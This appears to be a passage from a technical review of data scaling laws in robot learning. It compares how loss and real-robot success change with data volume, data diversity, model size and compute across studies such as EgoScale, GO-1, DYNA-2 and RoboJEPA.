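Language scaling laws count tokens and treat each one as equally informative. That assumption fits robot data less well because many recordings resemble each other. Trajectories recorded in the same kitchen share its lighting and objects, and each site may have only one kind of robot. Counting frames or hours ignores this overlap. *Physical AI* compares the effect to repeated text, whose benefit to language models falls rapidly after about four passes.

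Statisticians have a formula that gives a sense of the size of the problem. If $K$ recordings come from one kitchen and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent recordings. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 recordings are worth 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 5.0. A neural network does more than estimate an average, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why a curve plotted against raw hours could flatten even when new recordings from other kitchens would still help.

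The mix of recordings also has to stay stable as the dataset grows. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept a driving dataset at 2 million examples but raised the number showing one rare type of situation from 4,972 to 21,836. The model's error in that situation fell by 33%. A law that depends only on the total number of examples would predict no change.

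Researchers could instead measure data by how useful it is. Nie, Liu and Wang (*Teach and Grow*, 2026) propose counting only experience that a robot has verified and can still reuse in a new scene. They would fix the scoring rule before testing and keep later results out of it, so that researchers could not adjust the unit until the curve fitted. They expect errors on future tasks to fall along a power law with a floor as this reusable experience grows, but this is still a hypothesis.

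### Data, model size and compute together

A model can stop improving because it has too little data, because it is too small or because its training was too short. A formula that separates the effects of data and model size is

$$L = E + \left(\frac{c}{D}\right)^a + \left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^b$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and $m$ and $b$ are constants like $c$ and $a$. Training a language model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget $B$, a bigger model means less data. The loss is lowest when $N$ grows in proportion to $B^{a/(a+b)}$ and $D$ in proportion to $B^{b/(a+b)}$. If the two exponents are equal, a budget 100 times larger should buy 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data.

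Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into parameters, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally fast. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters and compute, and to the settings of the training software. So even for language models, the scaling exponents depended partly on how they were measured.

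In robotics, a scaling curve that varies only the amount of data can mislead in either direction. If Generalist had studied only its smallest models, it would have concluded that more data no longer helped. Cowling would likewise have underestimated the value of extra demonstrations if he had trained every model for the same short time. For one of his models, ten times more training steps cut the error on held-out recordings by only 2% with 12 demonstrations, but by 29% with 200.

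The driving team avoided this by training each model until it stopped improving. But the largest dataset had 400 times as many examples as the smallest and needed about 50 times as many training steps, so the team's data curve also includes a large increase in compute. Few robotics studies try to separate the effects of data and compute. Of the 327 papers that Sartor and Thompson reviewed, 26 varied the amount of data, 22 varied model size and one varied compute.

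The budget also has to include the cost of collecting data. The formula $6ND$ covers only arithmetic, which is reasonable when text is nearly free but not when the data comes from teleoperation. If $p$ is the price of one operation and $q$ is the cost of collecting one unit of data, the total cost is $D(6pN + q)$. When $q$ is much larger than $6pN$, making the model bigger adds little to the total. A robot developer should therefore train a larger model than the language rule recommends for the same amount of data, at least until the model becomes too slow to control the robot.

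Using 500,000 hours of driving recordings, Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. *Physical AI* warns against applying this result to robots that handle objects, because recordings are far cheaper to collect with cars.

### Other robots, other laboratories

A scaling law that holds for one robot in one laboratory may describe only that laboratory's tasks and methods. In a study of behaviour cloning and world models by Pearce and colleagues, the exponent for compute ranged from 0.03 to 0.31 depending on the task, the network design and the method of converting inputs into tokens. Halving the loss takes about nine times the compute at an exponent of 0.31 and about ten billion times the compute at 0.03.

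Success on a robot is also hard to compare between laboratories. Lin and colleagues tested their policies blind, in random order and from identical starting positions. They still warn against comparing scores from two of their own test sessions, held in the same eight rooms, because object positions and conditions varied. Other laboratories would therefore probably not reproduce their scores, but they might reproduce the exponent $a$. If one laboratory's tests produce, say, 50% more failures at every amount of data, only the constant $c$ changes.

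### Whether lower error means a better robot

Most fitted curves, in language and in robotics, describe a loss. Luo Jianlan of AgiBot objects to this in the interview that Cheng adapted. He says language models have a fairly stable statistical relation between loss and capability, but nobody should assume that robots do too. A falling loss shows that the model fits existing recordings better. Whether it can work in a new place, cope with rare disturbances and recover from its mistakes only becomes clear in deployment, which is why Luo calls performance there the "gold standard".

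Roboticists have known for years that the policy with the lowest validation loss may not perform best. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the widely used robomimic benchmark, tested policies at regular intervals during training with 50 simulated rollouts each. According to Cowling's account of the results, the version with the lowest validation loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

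Lin, Hu and colleagues recorded 30 human demonstrations for each test object or environment and calculated the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the person's. They compared this error with the scores testers gave the policy for each stage of the task on a real robot. In one experiment on pouring water, the error fell steadily as the scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. In another, the correlation was only −0.73, and the error rose when they increased the number of training objects to 16, although the robot did slightly better.

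Changing the training method caused a larger mismatch between error and performance on the robot. A policy trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters had a lower error than a fully retrained one (0.0049 against 0.0060) but scored worse on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). The researchers found no pattern in these anomalies and now use the error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

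Part of the problem is that the error is averaged over the whole recording. When a robot moves a bottle, it has to grasp the neck precisely, but it can carry the bottle high or low. Carrying takes up most of the recording and people do it in different ways, so it dominates the average error. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent mark the moments that decide success, such as grasps and insertions, and measured the error only there. They also allowed for small differences in timing.

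They tested both measures on 27 versions of a policy in simulation. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more successes. The correlation was −0.61 for the ordinary error and −0.87 for the new one. When only the amount of training data varied, the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90, so versions with more error generally succeeded more often. This comparison had only five versions, but a data scaling law relies on it. The new measure's correlation there was −0.70, which has the correct sign. The new measure does not replace rollouts, and its correlation across all the versions weakened to −0.69 when the robot faced tasks missing from the training data.

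Cowling's experiment shows that a model's prediction error can fall steadily with more data even when the robot does almost nothing. As he increased the demonstrations from 12 to 200, held-out action error fell by 31% to 40% for every type of model, including one whose arm rarely left its rest pose. Its training recordings began with a short pause before the demonstrator moved, and the model had apparently learned to stay still. When he cut the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 5% to 49%, but nothing in the validation results predicted this improvement.

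Cowling's results are more encouraging for rollouts in which the arm moved. In those, the correlation between error and success was −0.81 for SmolVLA, a small VLA. Across all rollouts, the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among models trained on the same number of demonstrations it did not predict success. He tested a single task on one cheap arm, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other robots.

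The choice of error metric also matters for policies that generate actions by removing noise, such as those trained with flow matching. Their validation loss measures how well they remove noise, not how accurate the finished actions are. In Cowling's training runs, this loss rose two- to fivefold while the actions stayed as accurate or improved. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have ended training a tenth of the way through.

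Zheng, Yang and colleagues found the same gap at a much larger scale when they trained driving models on 10,000 to 4 million examples from over 30,000 hours of driving. In open-loop tests, which compare the model's planned path with the human driver's, the error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188 and a correlation of −0.963. In closed-loop tests, the model steered a simulated car, so its errors affected the situations it faced next. The total closed-loop score did not follow a power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with data, the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, and gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

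That result does not rule out a closed-loop law. The open-loop tests used 1,300 recordings, while the closed-loop tests used only 100 reconstructed scenes, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues say they had not fully aligned the two settings. They also plotted raw scores, but a power law would more naturally describe the shortfall from a perfect score, since the score cannot rise forever.

Other driving studies have used closed-loop measures that are closer to what a passenger cares about. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of data and reported measures including the average distance between failures in a simulator. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found power laws for reaching the goal and for collisions in closed-loop simulation. Its plots for individual driving situations leave out models with no collisions,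 because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero.

Loss tracks success better when the robot uses the model's predictions directly to choose its actions. RoboJEPA predicts the outcomes of many possible actions and chooses the ones whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, so a more accurate prediction should lead to a better choice. Larger models with lower prediction error were better at moving a simulated arm to a target position. But when the arm had to go around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with 1 billion. The trend returned after the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

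Even then, success did not rise as smoothly as the loss fell. No model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about $10^{22}$ operations. One reason for such jumps is that a task often requires many steps to go right. A robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time, and raising the success rate per step to 99% lets it finish 90% of the time. With an exponent of 0.3, cutting the failures per step from 10% to 1% would take over 2,000 times the data, and most of the improvement in finished tasks could come late in that range.

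Luo is right that nobody can take the link between loss and success for granted, though some of these experiments found a strong one. The link tends to hold among similar models on the same task and to fail when the training method changes or the robot meets situations missing from the recordings. Companies that report a loss curve can check the link for their own models, and *EgoScale* reports a close correlation between loss and success. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) sets out to test whether gains from over 100,000 hours of pretraining data carry over to real robots after post-training.

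Researchers can also fit the law to failures, as *The Curse of Precision* (2026) does for three simulated tasks. On real robots, this requires more rollouts as policies improve. Observing ten failures takes about 20 rollouts of a policy that fails half the time and about 1,000 of one that fails 1% of the time.

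## The scaling curves reported so far

Researchers first looked for a robot scaling law in existing results. In their 2024 review, Sartor and Thompson fitted curves to published experiments that varied data, model size or compute. They concluded that robot performance improves as a power law in these inputs, and notably faster than performance on language tasks. They expected more data and compute to bring large gains because robots still did poorly on many tasks.

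Part of that speed may come from which experiments are run and published. Academic experiments usually start from very small datasets, where the first additions help most, and laboratories have little reason to publish a plot in which more data made no difference. The papers also measured success on different robots and tasks, so a curve combining their results does not describe any particular system. In late 2025, groups with thousands of hours of recordings began publishing their own curves.

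### Model size and data in GEN-0

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes one scaling experiment on model size and another on data, both drawing on the company's 270,000 hours of recordings.

In Generalist's experiment on model size, the 1-billion-parameter models stalled while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist measured how well each model predicted the next actions in a long task absent from training, and the 7-billion-parameter models did best. It compares the stall to "ossification", which language researchers had seen only in networks of around 10 million parameters. It calls the difference between the smaller and larger models a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill requires a minimum amount of compute.

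The formula with separate terms for data and model size could also explain the stall without a threshold, because a small model has a large model term that extra data cannot reduce. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and a hundredfold increase in data has brought the data term down to 0.05. If the model term is 0.20 at 1 billion parameters, it is 0.11 at 7 billion. The next hundredfold increase in data then cuts total error by 15% for the small model and 23% for the large one. Both curves flatten smoothly, but the small model's flattens sooner. A real threshold would produce a much sharper break somewhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters, but Generalist reports no models in that range. Where the stall begins matters because many VLAs fall in that range, including $\pi_0$ with 3.3 billion parameters.

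Generalist pretrained models on different-sized subsets of its recordings, then post-trained each model on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error in predicting held-out actions on all 16 sets. The improvement can't come from overlap between the pretraining and post-training recordings, because different people collected them in entirely different places.

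For a fixed amount of post-training, Generalist fits the error on a task set as a power law in the number of pretraining "action trajectories", with no error floor. The company uses the formula to estimate how much pretraining data a customer's task needs and how much task-specific data extra pretraining could replace. For example, it forecasts the error on sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes at 1 billion action trajectories.

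Generalist does not define "action trajectory", so it is unclear how far that forecast extrapolates beyond its existing data. If a trajectory is a whole recording of about 30 seconds, like the average episode in PDRVLA's gripper data, a billion trajectories total 8.3 million hours, or 31 times the company's dataset. If it is a one-second window of movement, like $\pi_0$'s action chunk, a billion total 278,000 hours, almost exactly what Generalist already had.

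Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of task-specific recordings for post-training, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often. The best results, up to 99% success in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with all of the more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings. This partly answers Luo's objection that a robot doesn't necessarily perform better when its model's loss falls.

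Outsiders can't check the law, though, because Generalist's text omits the constant, the exponent and the amount of data behind each point. It also reports no test of the law's predictions on a run left out of the fit. Without the exponent, nobody else can calculate how much more data would halve the error. Another problem is that the formula has no error floor, which implies that enough data would remove all error.

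### Log-linear fits to video of people

Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA published their numbers in February 2026. For EgoScale, they pretrained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video. They tested each version on 2,000 unseen episodes, taking 20 random moments from each. At every moment they averaged 16 of the model's predictions and measured the squared difference from the person's estimated wrist and hand motion. Models with only 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first and then stalled or got worse as they overfitted, so the researchers recorded the lowest loss that each version reached. These five values lie almost exactly on the line

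$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.9983, meaning that the line accounts for 99.83% of the variation between them.

The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the formula would then yield a loss of −0.006 at 20,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. If $D$ is instead in thousands of hours, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, a drop of 37%.

The high $R^2$ does not establish that the relation is log-linear. A power law through the two end points, with an exponent of about 0.16, stays within 3% of the line at the three sizes between them. At a million hours, however, the line gives a loss of 0.003 and the power law gives 0.008. The line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, less than several companies plan to collect, so the loss must depart from the line before then.

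Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond their data, but report no evidence of diminishing returns. This holds for each doubling of the data but not for each added hour. On their line, going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowers the loss by 0.002, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each added hour in the second range lowers the loss by a tenth as much on average.

Two later groups repeated the experiment with other kinds of human recordings. Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, used stereo video, in which two side-by-side lenses give cues about depth. Their model predicts future video as well as actions. They trained it on subsets of 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, each contained in the next and with the same mix of sources, and obtained

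$$L \approx 0.101 - 0.005 \ln D$$

This formula does work in hours, and it gives a loss of 0.063 at the smallest size and 0.051 at the largest, an 18% drop over a tenfold increase in data. The hours are approximate, because Bi and colleagues count them before discarding poor recordings, and the stereo sources they list add up to about 17,400 hours, not 20,000. The test recordings are separate trajectories, but they may come from the same homes and workers as the training data, which would make the test easier than one in new places.

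Researchers at Alibaba studied a humanoid robot that walks while it handles objects. For *λ0*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people doing chores, shopping and carrying things, using a camera and body trackers. They used these recordings for mid-training, after pretraining on public video of hands. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, describe the same dataset and report identical losses and robot scores, so the two papers count as one study. However, Xu, Chen and colleagues start training the part of the model that produces actions in the second stage, while Xu, Wu and colleagues start in the first, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

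The Alibaba team trained the same model on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the recordings (25 to 500 hours). It measured the loss on two test sets of separate recording sessions, one representative of the whole dataset and the other limited to sessions with especially reliable motion labels. From the smallest subset to the largest, the loss fell by 35.5% on the representative set and by 40.6% on the reliably labeled one. Log-linear fits had $R^2$ values of 0.987 and 0.990.

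This experiment shows how much the training schedule can affect a data curve. With 25 hours of data, the loss on the representative set reached its minimum after 6,000 updates, then rose by 25% before training ended at 100,000. If the team had compared the final models, more data would have appeared to cut the loss by about 48%. The model trained on all 500 hours reached its lowest loss at 98,000 or 99,000 updates, just before training stopped. It might have improved with more training, in which case the curve understates the benefit of the last doubling of data.

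The team warns that it trained each version only once and that its fits do not support extrapolation. If extended, its fitted lines would reach zero error at very roughly 100,000 hours on the representative set and 40,000 on the clean one, compared with about 3 million hours for EgoScale and 590 million for *Motus2*. In all these studies, error falls steadily with the logarithm of the data over the ranges tested, but the results don't show what happens at 10 million hours.

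### What the robots gained

Three of the human-data studies tested robots at every data size. Zheng and colleagues post-trained each model without mid-training and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining data to 0.71 with 20,000. In the Alibaba study, average progress on four household tasks rose with each increase in data.

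| Whole-body human data | None | 25 hours | 50 hours | 125 hours | 250 hours | 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress in *λ0* | 59.9% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Complete successes rose from 9 out of 40 rollouts without the human data to 25 out of 40 with all of it. The human data is the likely cause, because robot demonstrations, model size and the length of post-training stayed the same.

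*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, from the company GigaAI (December 2026), does not fit a scaling law to its results. The team pretrained on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of egocentric data. It gave every version the same number of training steps, repeating the smaller subsets as needed, and kept the robot and simulated data fixed. Progress and success both improved with each increase in egocentric data. Between 0 and 7,831 hours, progress rose from 69.4% to 87.5%, and success rose from 40 to 52 of 80 rollouts. The gain in success is about as large as the 95% margin of error, so it is not conclusive by itself.

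The steady rise in scores with more data is stronger evidence than any one comparison. If the amount of data made no difference, five scores would rise in order by chance one time in 120, and six scores one time in 720. Several groups have independently found this pattern, so it is hard to doubt that more human data helps robots in this range. The shape of the curve is much less certain, because gains of three to five points are within the noise of a few dozen rollouts.

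These gains depended on labels for arm and hand motion, without which the GigaAI team's full 7,831 hours of video raised progress by only 1.1 points instead of 18.1. A curve plotted in hours therefore holds only for one way of labelling them. The human recordings also replaced some robot data. With a quarter of the usual robot demonstrations, the team's model outperformed $\pi_{0.5}$, a newer version of $\pi_0$, which had all of them. Generalist AI says its power law can quantify this kind of exchange.

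Dyna Robotics (2026), a company that sells robots, reported the scaling curve with the widest range. It announced in August that it had trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of egocentric video. It claimed the first "human-to-robot scaling law" and said that performance improves smoothly and predictably with every added hour. EgoScale had already linked human data to robot scores six months earlier, but only up to 20,000 hours.

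Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that Dyna trained four models, on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. After post-training with robot data, the models averaged 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks. The score for turning a key in a lockbox was 0% with up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million. If that task is one of the 14 and all of them count equally, it accounts for about 6 of the 8 percentage points gained between the last two models.

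The loss curve reported for DYNA-2 has no floor, meaning no term for error that more data cannot remove. gmagazine gives the fit as $0.0691\,D^{-0.018}$, with $D$ in hours. Under this fit, halving the error would take about $5 \times 10^{16}$ times as much data, and a thousandfold increase in data cuts it by only 12%. Yet the robot's score more than doubled over that thousandfold increase. A likely reason is that most of the error is unavoidable, because people do the same job in different ways. If 0.050 of the error were unavoidable, the rest would have fallen from 0.011 to 0.004, which is an exponent of 0.15, close to the value for EgoScale. An exponent fitted without a floor may therefore depend more on how much people's movements vary than on how quickly the model learns.

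### The cost of a small exponent

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues pretrained AgiBot's model GO-1 on samples of AgiBot World, a dataset of about a million demonstrations, all from one type of robot. They then post-trained it on recordings of four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Testers ran ten trials of each task in familiar conditions, ten with new objects and surroundings, and ten with visual distractions. They scored every action in a trial as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the results.

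GO-1 scored 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with 1 million. The remaining gap to a perfect score was 0.53, then 0.47, then 0.42. The first and last of these give an exponent of

$$a = \frac{\ln(0.53/0.42)}{\ln 10} \approx 0.10$$

Halving the gap takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much data, or about 1,000 times. The published exponent of −0.08 (the minus sign only means that the gap shrinks) raises this to about 5,800 times. That fit needed a substitute fourth point in addition to the three real ones, so the 5,800 figure is no more reliable than the 1,000 figure.

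AgiBot would need between 1 billion and 5.8 billion demonstrations to raise the score from 0.58 to 0.79. Ye and colleagues count 2,976 hours in a million AgiBot World episodes, so this comes to between 3 million and 17 million hours of teleoperation. Robots would have to record nearly all of it, and the model would still get about a fifth of its actions wrong.

Small errors in the scores can change the factor enormously, because it depends on $1/a$, which changes sharply with $a$ when $a$ is close to zero. Shi and colleagues also report a score of 0.46 for a model pretrained on a 10% sample of every task, and using that as the starting score lowers the factor from about 1,000 to about 570. If the scores at the two ends were each off by 0.03 in opposite directions, which is plausible for averages of 120 trials, the factor could be anywhere from about 80 to almost 4 million.

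The same calculation gives very different results for the other studies. Each row of the table uses only the scores at the smallest nonzero and largest amounts of data, and assumes that a perfect score is possible.

| Study | Data | Robot score | Exponent | Extra data to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.29 | 11 times |
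| *λ0* | 25 to 500 hours of human motion | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 31 times |
| GO-1, Shi and colleagues | 100,000 to 1 million robot demonstrations | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| DYNA-2, Topic Queue | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | 0.20 to 0.53 | 0.08 | 8,000 times |

These exponents come from different tasks, robots and scoring rules, so they don't show that one kind of data is better than another. The two steep exponents cover less data than the two shallow ones, which could mean that gains slow at scale, but DYNA-2 improved fastest between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. A company that believed the EgoScale row would plan to collect ten times as much data, while one that believed the GO-1 row would look for another method.

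### A law that predicted larger models

RoboJEPA fitted a law that closely forecast the error of larger world models left out of the fit. In the other studies, researchers either fitted a formula only to results they already had or fitted none.

Zholus and colleagues fitted a scaling law for compute. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, using from $2 \times 10^{19}$ to $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, a nearly 5,000-fold range. All the models were trained on the same recordings from 23 public datasets, with 6,692 hours of actions from 12 kinds of robot. At each level of compute, the team kept only the lowest error that any model size reached, so the curve shows what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute by choosing the right model size. None of the data curves in this section includes this selection step, except possibly GEN-0's,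 whose fits are undisclosed.

The formula that forecast best was the power law with a changing exponent,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ is the error floor and the other letters are fitted constants. On recordings from a real robot arm, it agrees closely with the plain power law within the tested range. At $10^{22}$ operations, both put the error at about 0.234. They disagree about how much of it more compute could remove, which is about 0.05 according to the plain power law and about 0.02 according to the better one.

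The fitted floor fell when Zholus and colleagues switched to longer predictions and sharper images in the last phase of training. It marks the limit of one training method on one dataset. A company that finds a floor in its own curve should not assume that the task itself prevents further progress.

RoboJEPA's law describes the error of a world model, not a policy, so its link to robot performance is less direct than in the other studies. The link still seems to hold on average. When the model grew from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, a real arm's success rate rose from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting and from 21% to 27% for pick-and-place. But the average progress score for pick-and-place, which gives credit for partial completion, fell from 49% to 42%.

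A law based on compute also can't be used to predict how much another 10,000 hours of recordings would improve a model. Zholus and colleagues made several training passes over the same recordings and think they have nearly exhausted them. They expect further progress to depend on more varied data, not on more parameters. This directly supports the claim that data is the bottleneck for this kind of model.

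### Repeated passes over the same data

Language researchers have a formula for this situation. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed that a model which repeats its training text learns as if it had a larger dataset, of size

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the amount of unique text, $R$ is the number of extra passes over it and $R^*$ is a fitted constant. They found an $R^*$ of about 15. Four extra passes are then worth about 3.5 times the original text, but no number of passes is worth more than about 15 times. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits a data-constrained law to a robot model. A fit of this kind estimates the value of another pass over old recordings, which is a different quantity from the value of new recordings.

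Most of the data curves mix the effect of data volume with the effect of repetition. The full EgoScale pretraining run took 100,000 steps of 8,192 examples each, or about 820 million examples. Its 20,000 hours of video contain more than 2 billion frames, so if each example starts from one frame, the model saw fewer than half of them. If EgoScale used the same number of steps for 1,000 hours of video, that model went through its data more than seven times. The loss at small sizes therefore reflects repetition as well as scarcity, while the full run may have been too short to use all its data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the frame count overstates how much the full run missed.

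To separate these effects, a laboratory would have to vary the number of passes and the amount of data independently at several model sizes. That takes dozens of large training runs. Experiments of this size are routine for language models, but each robot model also needs its own set of rollouts.

### The curves against the tests

No robot scaling curve meets all the requirements for a useful scaling law. RoboJEPA comes closest to meeting those for prediction and for varying model size with compute, but it holds the data fixed. DYNA-2 covers the widest range of data, but the evidence for it is a company announcement and accounts of its results.

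Other laboratories have barely started to replicate these results. *Motus2* comes closest, having found the same log-linear form as EgoScale with a different model. But a power law through the end points of *Motus2*'s curve has an exponent of about 0.09, compared with 0.16 for EgoScale. The two studies may also share some data, because 6,000 hours of *Motus2*'s stereo video came from a supplier listed as EgoScale. The studies reported so far measure data in different units (raw hours, filtered hours, demonstrations and undefined action trajectories), and none shows that a unit stays equally useful when the mix of recordings changes.

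| Curve | Range, largest to smallest | Points in the fit | Robot trials along the curve | Forecast checked on results left out | Model size also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, Generalist AI | not stated | not stated | yes, blind | none reported | yes, in a separate experiment |
| EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues | 20 times | 5 | yes | no | no |
| *Motus2* | 10 times | 4 | no | no | no |
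| *λ0* | 20 times | 5 | yes | no | no |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 4 times, plus a model without the data | no fit | yes | no | no |
| DYNA-2, Dyna Robotics | 1,000 times | 4 | yes | unclear | unclear |
| GO-1, Shi and colleagues | 10 times | 3, plus a substitute | yes | none reported | no |
| RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues | nearly 5,000 times, in compute | best results of models up to 2 billion parameters | yes, by model size | yes, at 4 and 8 billion parameters | yes |

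## Varied data against more of the same data

Most reported scaling curves show data volume only in hours or demonstrations, regardless of what the recordings contain. A company that records one shirt on one table 1,000 times has the same volume of data as a company that records 1,000 shirts in 1,000 homes, but the second company's data has far more *diversity* because it covers more scenes and objects. Accuracy is separate from diversity, since either company could track hand motions well or badly.

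*Physical AI* describes the advantage of data diversity over volume as the most consistent finding in this research. It also says that controlled studies remain rare and calls for experiments that vary quantity and diversity independently while keeping the training procedure fixed.

### Scenes, objects and demonstrations

The best-known evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. They used hand-held grippers to record two main tasks. In the first, the robot picks up a bottle, pours from it into a mug and sets it on a coaster. In the second, it picks up a computer mouse, sometimes after nudging it straight, and places it on a pad. Testers gave each step up to 3 points, and a policy's score is its share of the available points. Every test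 used a new room, new objects or both.

The team ran three versions of the experiment on each task: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms, each with its own object. They recorded 120 demonstrations per object or room. From each collection they drew subsets with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or rooms, and kept between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations for each. They trained a policy on every combination with more than 100 demonstrations in total, for 21 policies per collection.

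Training on more objects and rooms raised scores, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Scores on unseen objects passed 0.8 with 8 training objects and 0.9 with 32. Unseen rooms were harder, and scores rose more slowly with the number of training rooms. In all three versions, the gap to a perfect score fell roughly as a power law.

The team predicted, but did not test, that policies trained on 1,191 room-object pairs would score 0.99 on the mouse task. Policies trained on 32 pairs scored about 0.93, so 37 times as many pairs would cut the gap to a perfect score from about 0.07 to 0.01. That implies an exponent of about 0.5, so halving the gap would take roughly four times as many pairs. By the same calculation, halving the gap for AgiBot's GO-1 would take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations.

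Scores did not follow a power law when more demonstrations were added in the same rooms. Lin and colleagues trained eight policies on between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations from 16 rooms with four objects in each, and scores on both tasks stopped improving at about 800. With 8, 16 and 32 room-object pairs, scores levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Based on the formula for correlated recordings, this is probably because recordings from one room soon stop adding independent information.

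With 16 rooms, performance levelled off at 800 demonstrations whether each room had one object or four, so the number of rooms seems to have set the limit. Using several objects per room helped when there were few rooms but made almost no difference with 16. The team therefore recommends visiting as many rooms as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations with one object in each.

They tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon, and in eight unseen rooms the policies succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. Success rates varied a lot between rooms, though, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for towels and 14 for chargers.

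The study has limits beyond fitting each curve to six points. Each policy learned a single task with one category of object, so the results don't show how many tasks a general-purpose robot must be trained on. The team tested only four tasks and one policy design, and it expects more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

The recipe also depends on how quickly people can move their equipment to a new room. A gripper fits in a bag. If a teleoperated robot took four hours to move and set up, and each demonstration took a minute, collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms would take about 155 hours, compared with 27 for the demonstrations alone. This is one reason to record people instead of robots. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of first-person video that 12,227 people recorded at their own work. The median contributor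 supplied 21 minutes. The dataset covers 15,548 environments, counting each person's own kitchen or workshop as one, compared with 564 scenes in the DROID robot dataset. Its makers have not yet published tests of robots trained on it.

### Later tests of the same idea

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and Xiaomi, ran the closest replication in *Choose What to Manipulate*. They gave their policies a box drawn around the target object in the camera image, so that the robot didn't have to work out from text which object to take. They varied the number of training objects from 1 to 16 on two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks. They trained 76 policies and tested each with 480 trials on unseen objects in an unseen room.

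Object variety again mattered more than the number of demonstrations. On the rubbish task, using all the demonstrations instead of half made a clear difference with 4 training objects and almost none with 16. With 16 objects and 50 demonstrations of each, scores reached about 85%. Power-law fits gave exponents of 0.76 and 0.72, so halving the gap to a perfect score would take about 2.5 times as many objects.

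Wu and colleagues doubt that the power law is the right formula, though. An exponential curve fitted both tasks better, with an $R^2$ of 0.994 against 0.944 on rubbish and 0.999 against 0.992 on drinks. Under a power law for the *gap*, the score approaches 100% as the gap shrinks towards zero, so their objection that a power law would let performance grow without bound doesn't apply. It matters more whether some gap would remain however many objects the policy saw, and five object counts are too few to settle this. A curve that levels off at a gap above zero also fitted better than the power law on rubbish, but the two were practically tied on drinks.

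The kind of variety also mattered. Among 20 random sets of 8 objects, those with more varied shapes produced much better policies for the rubbish task, where objects differ greatly in shape. Shape variety made little difference for drinks.

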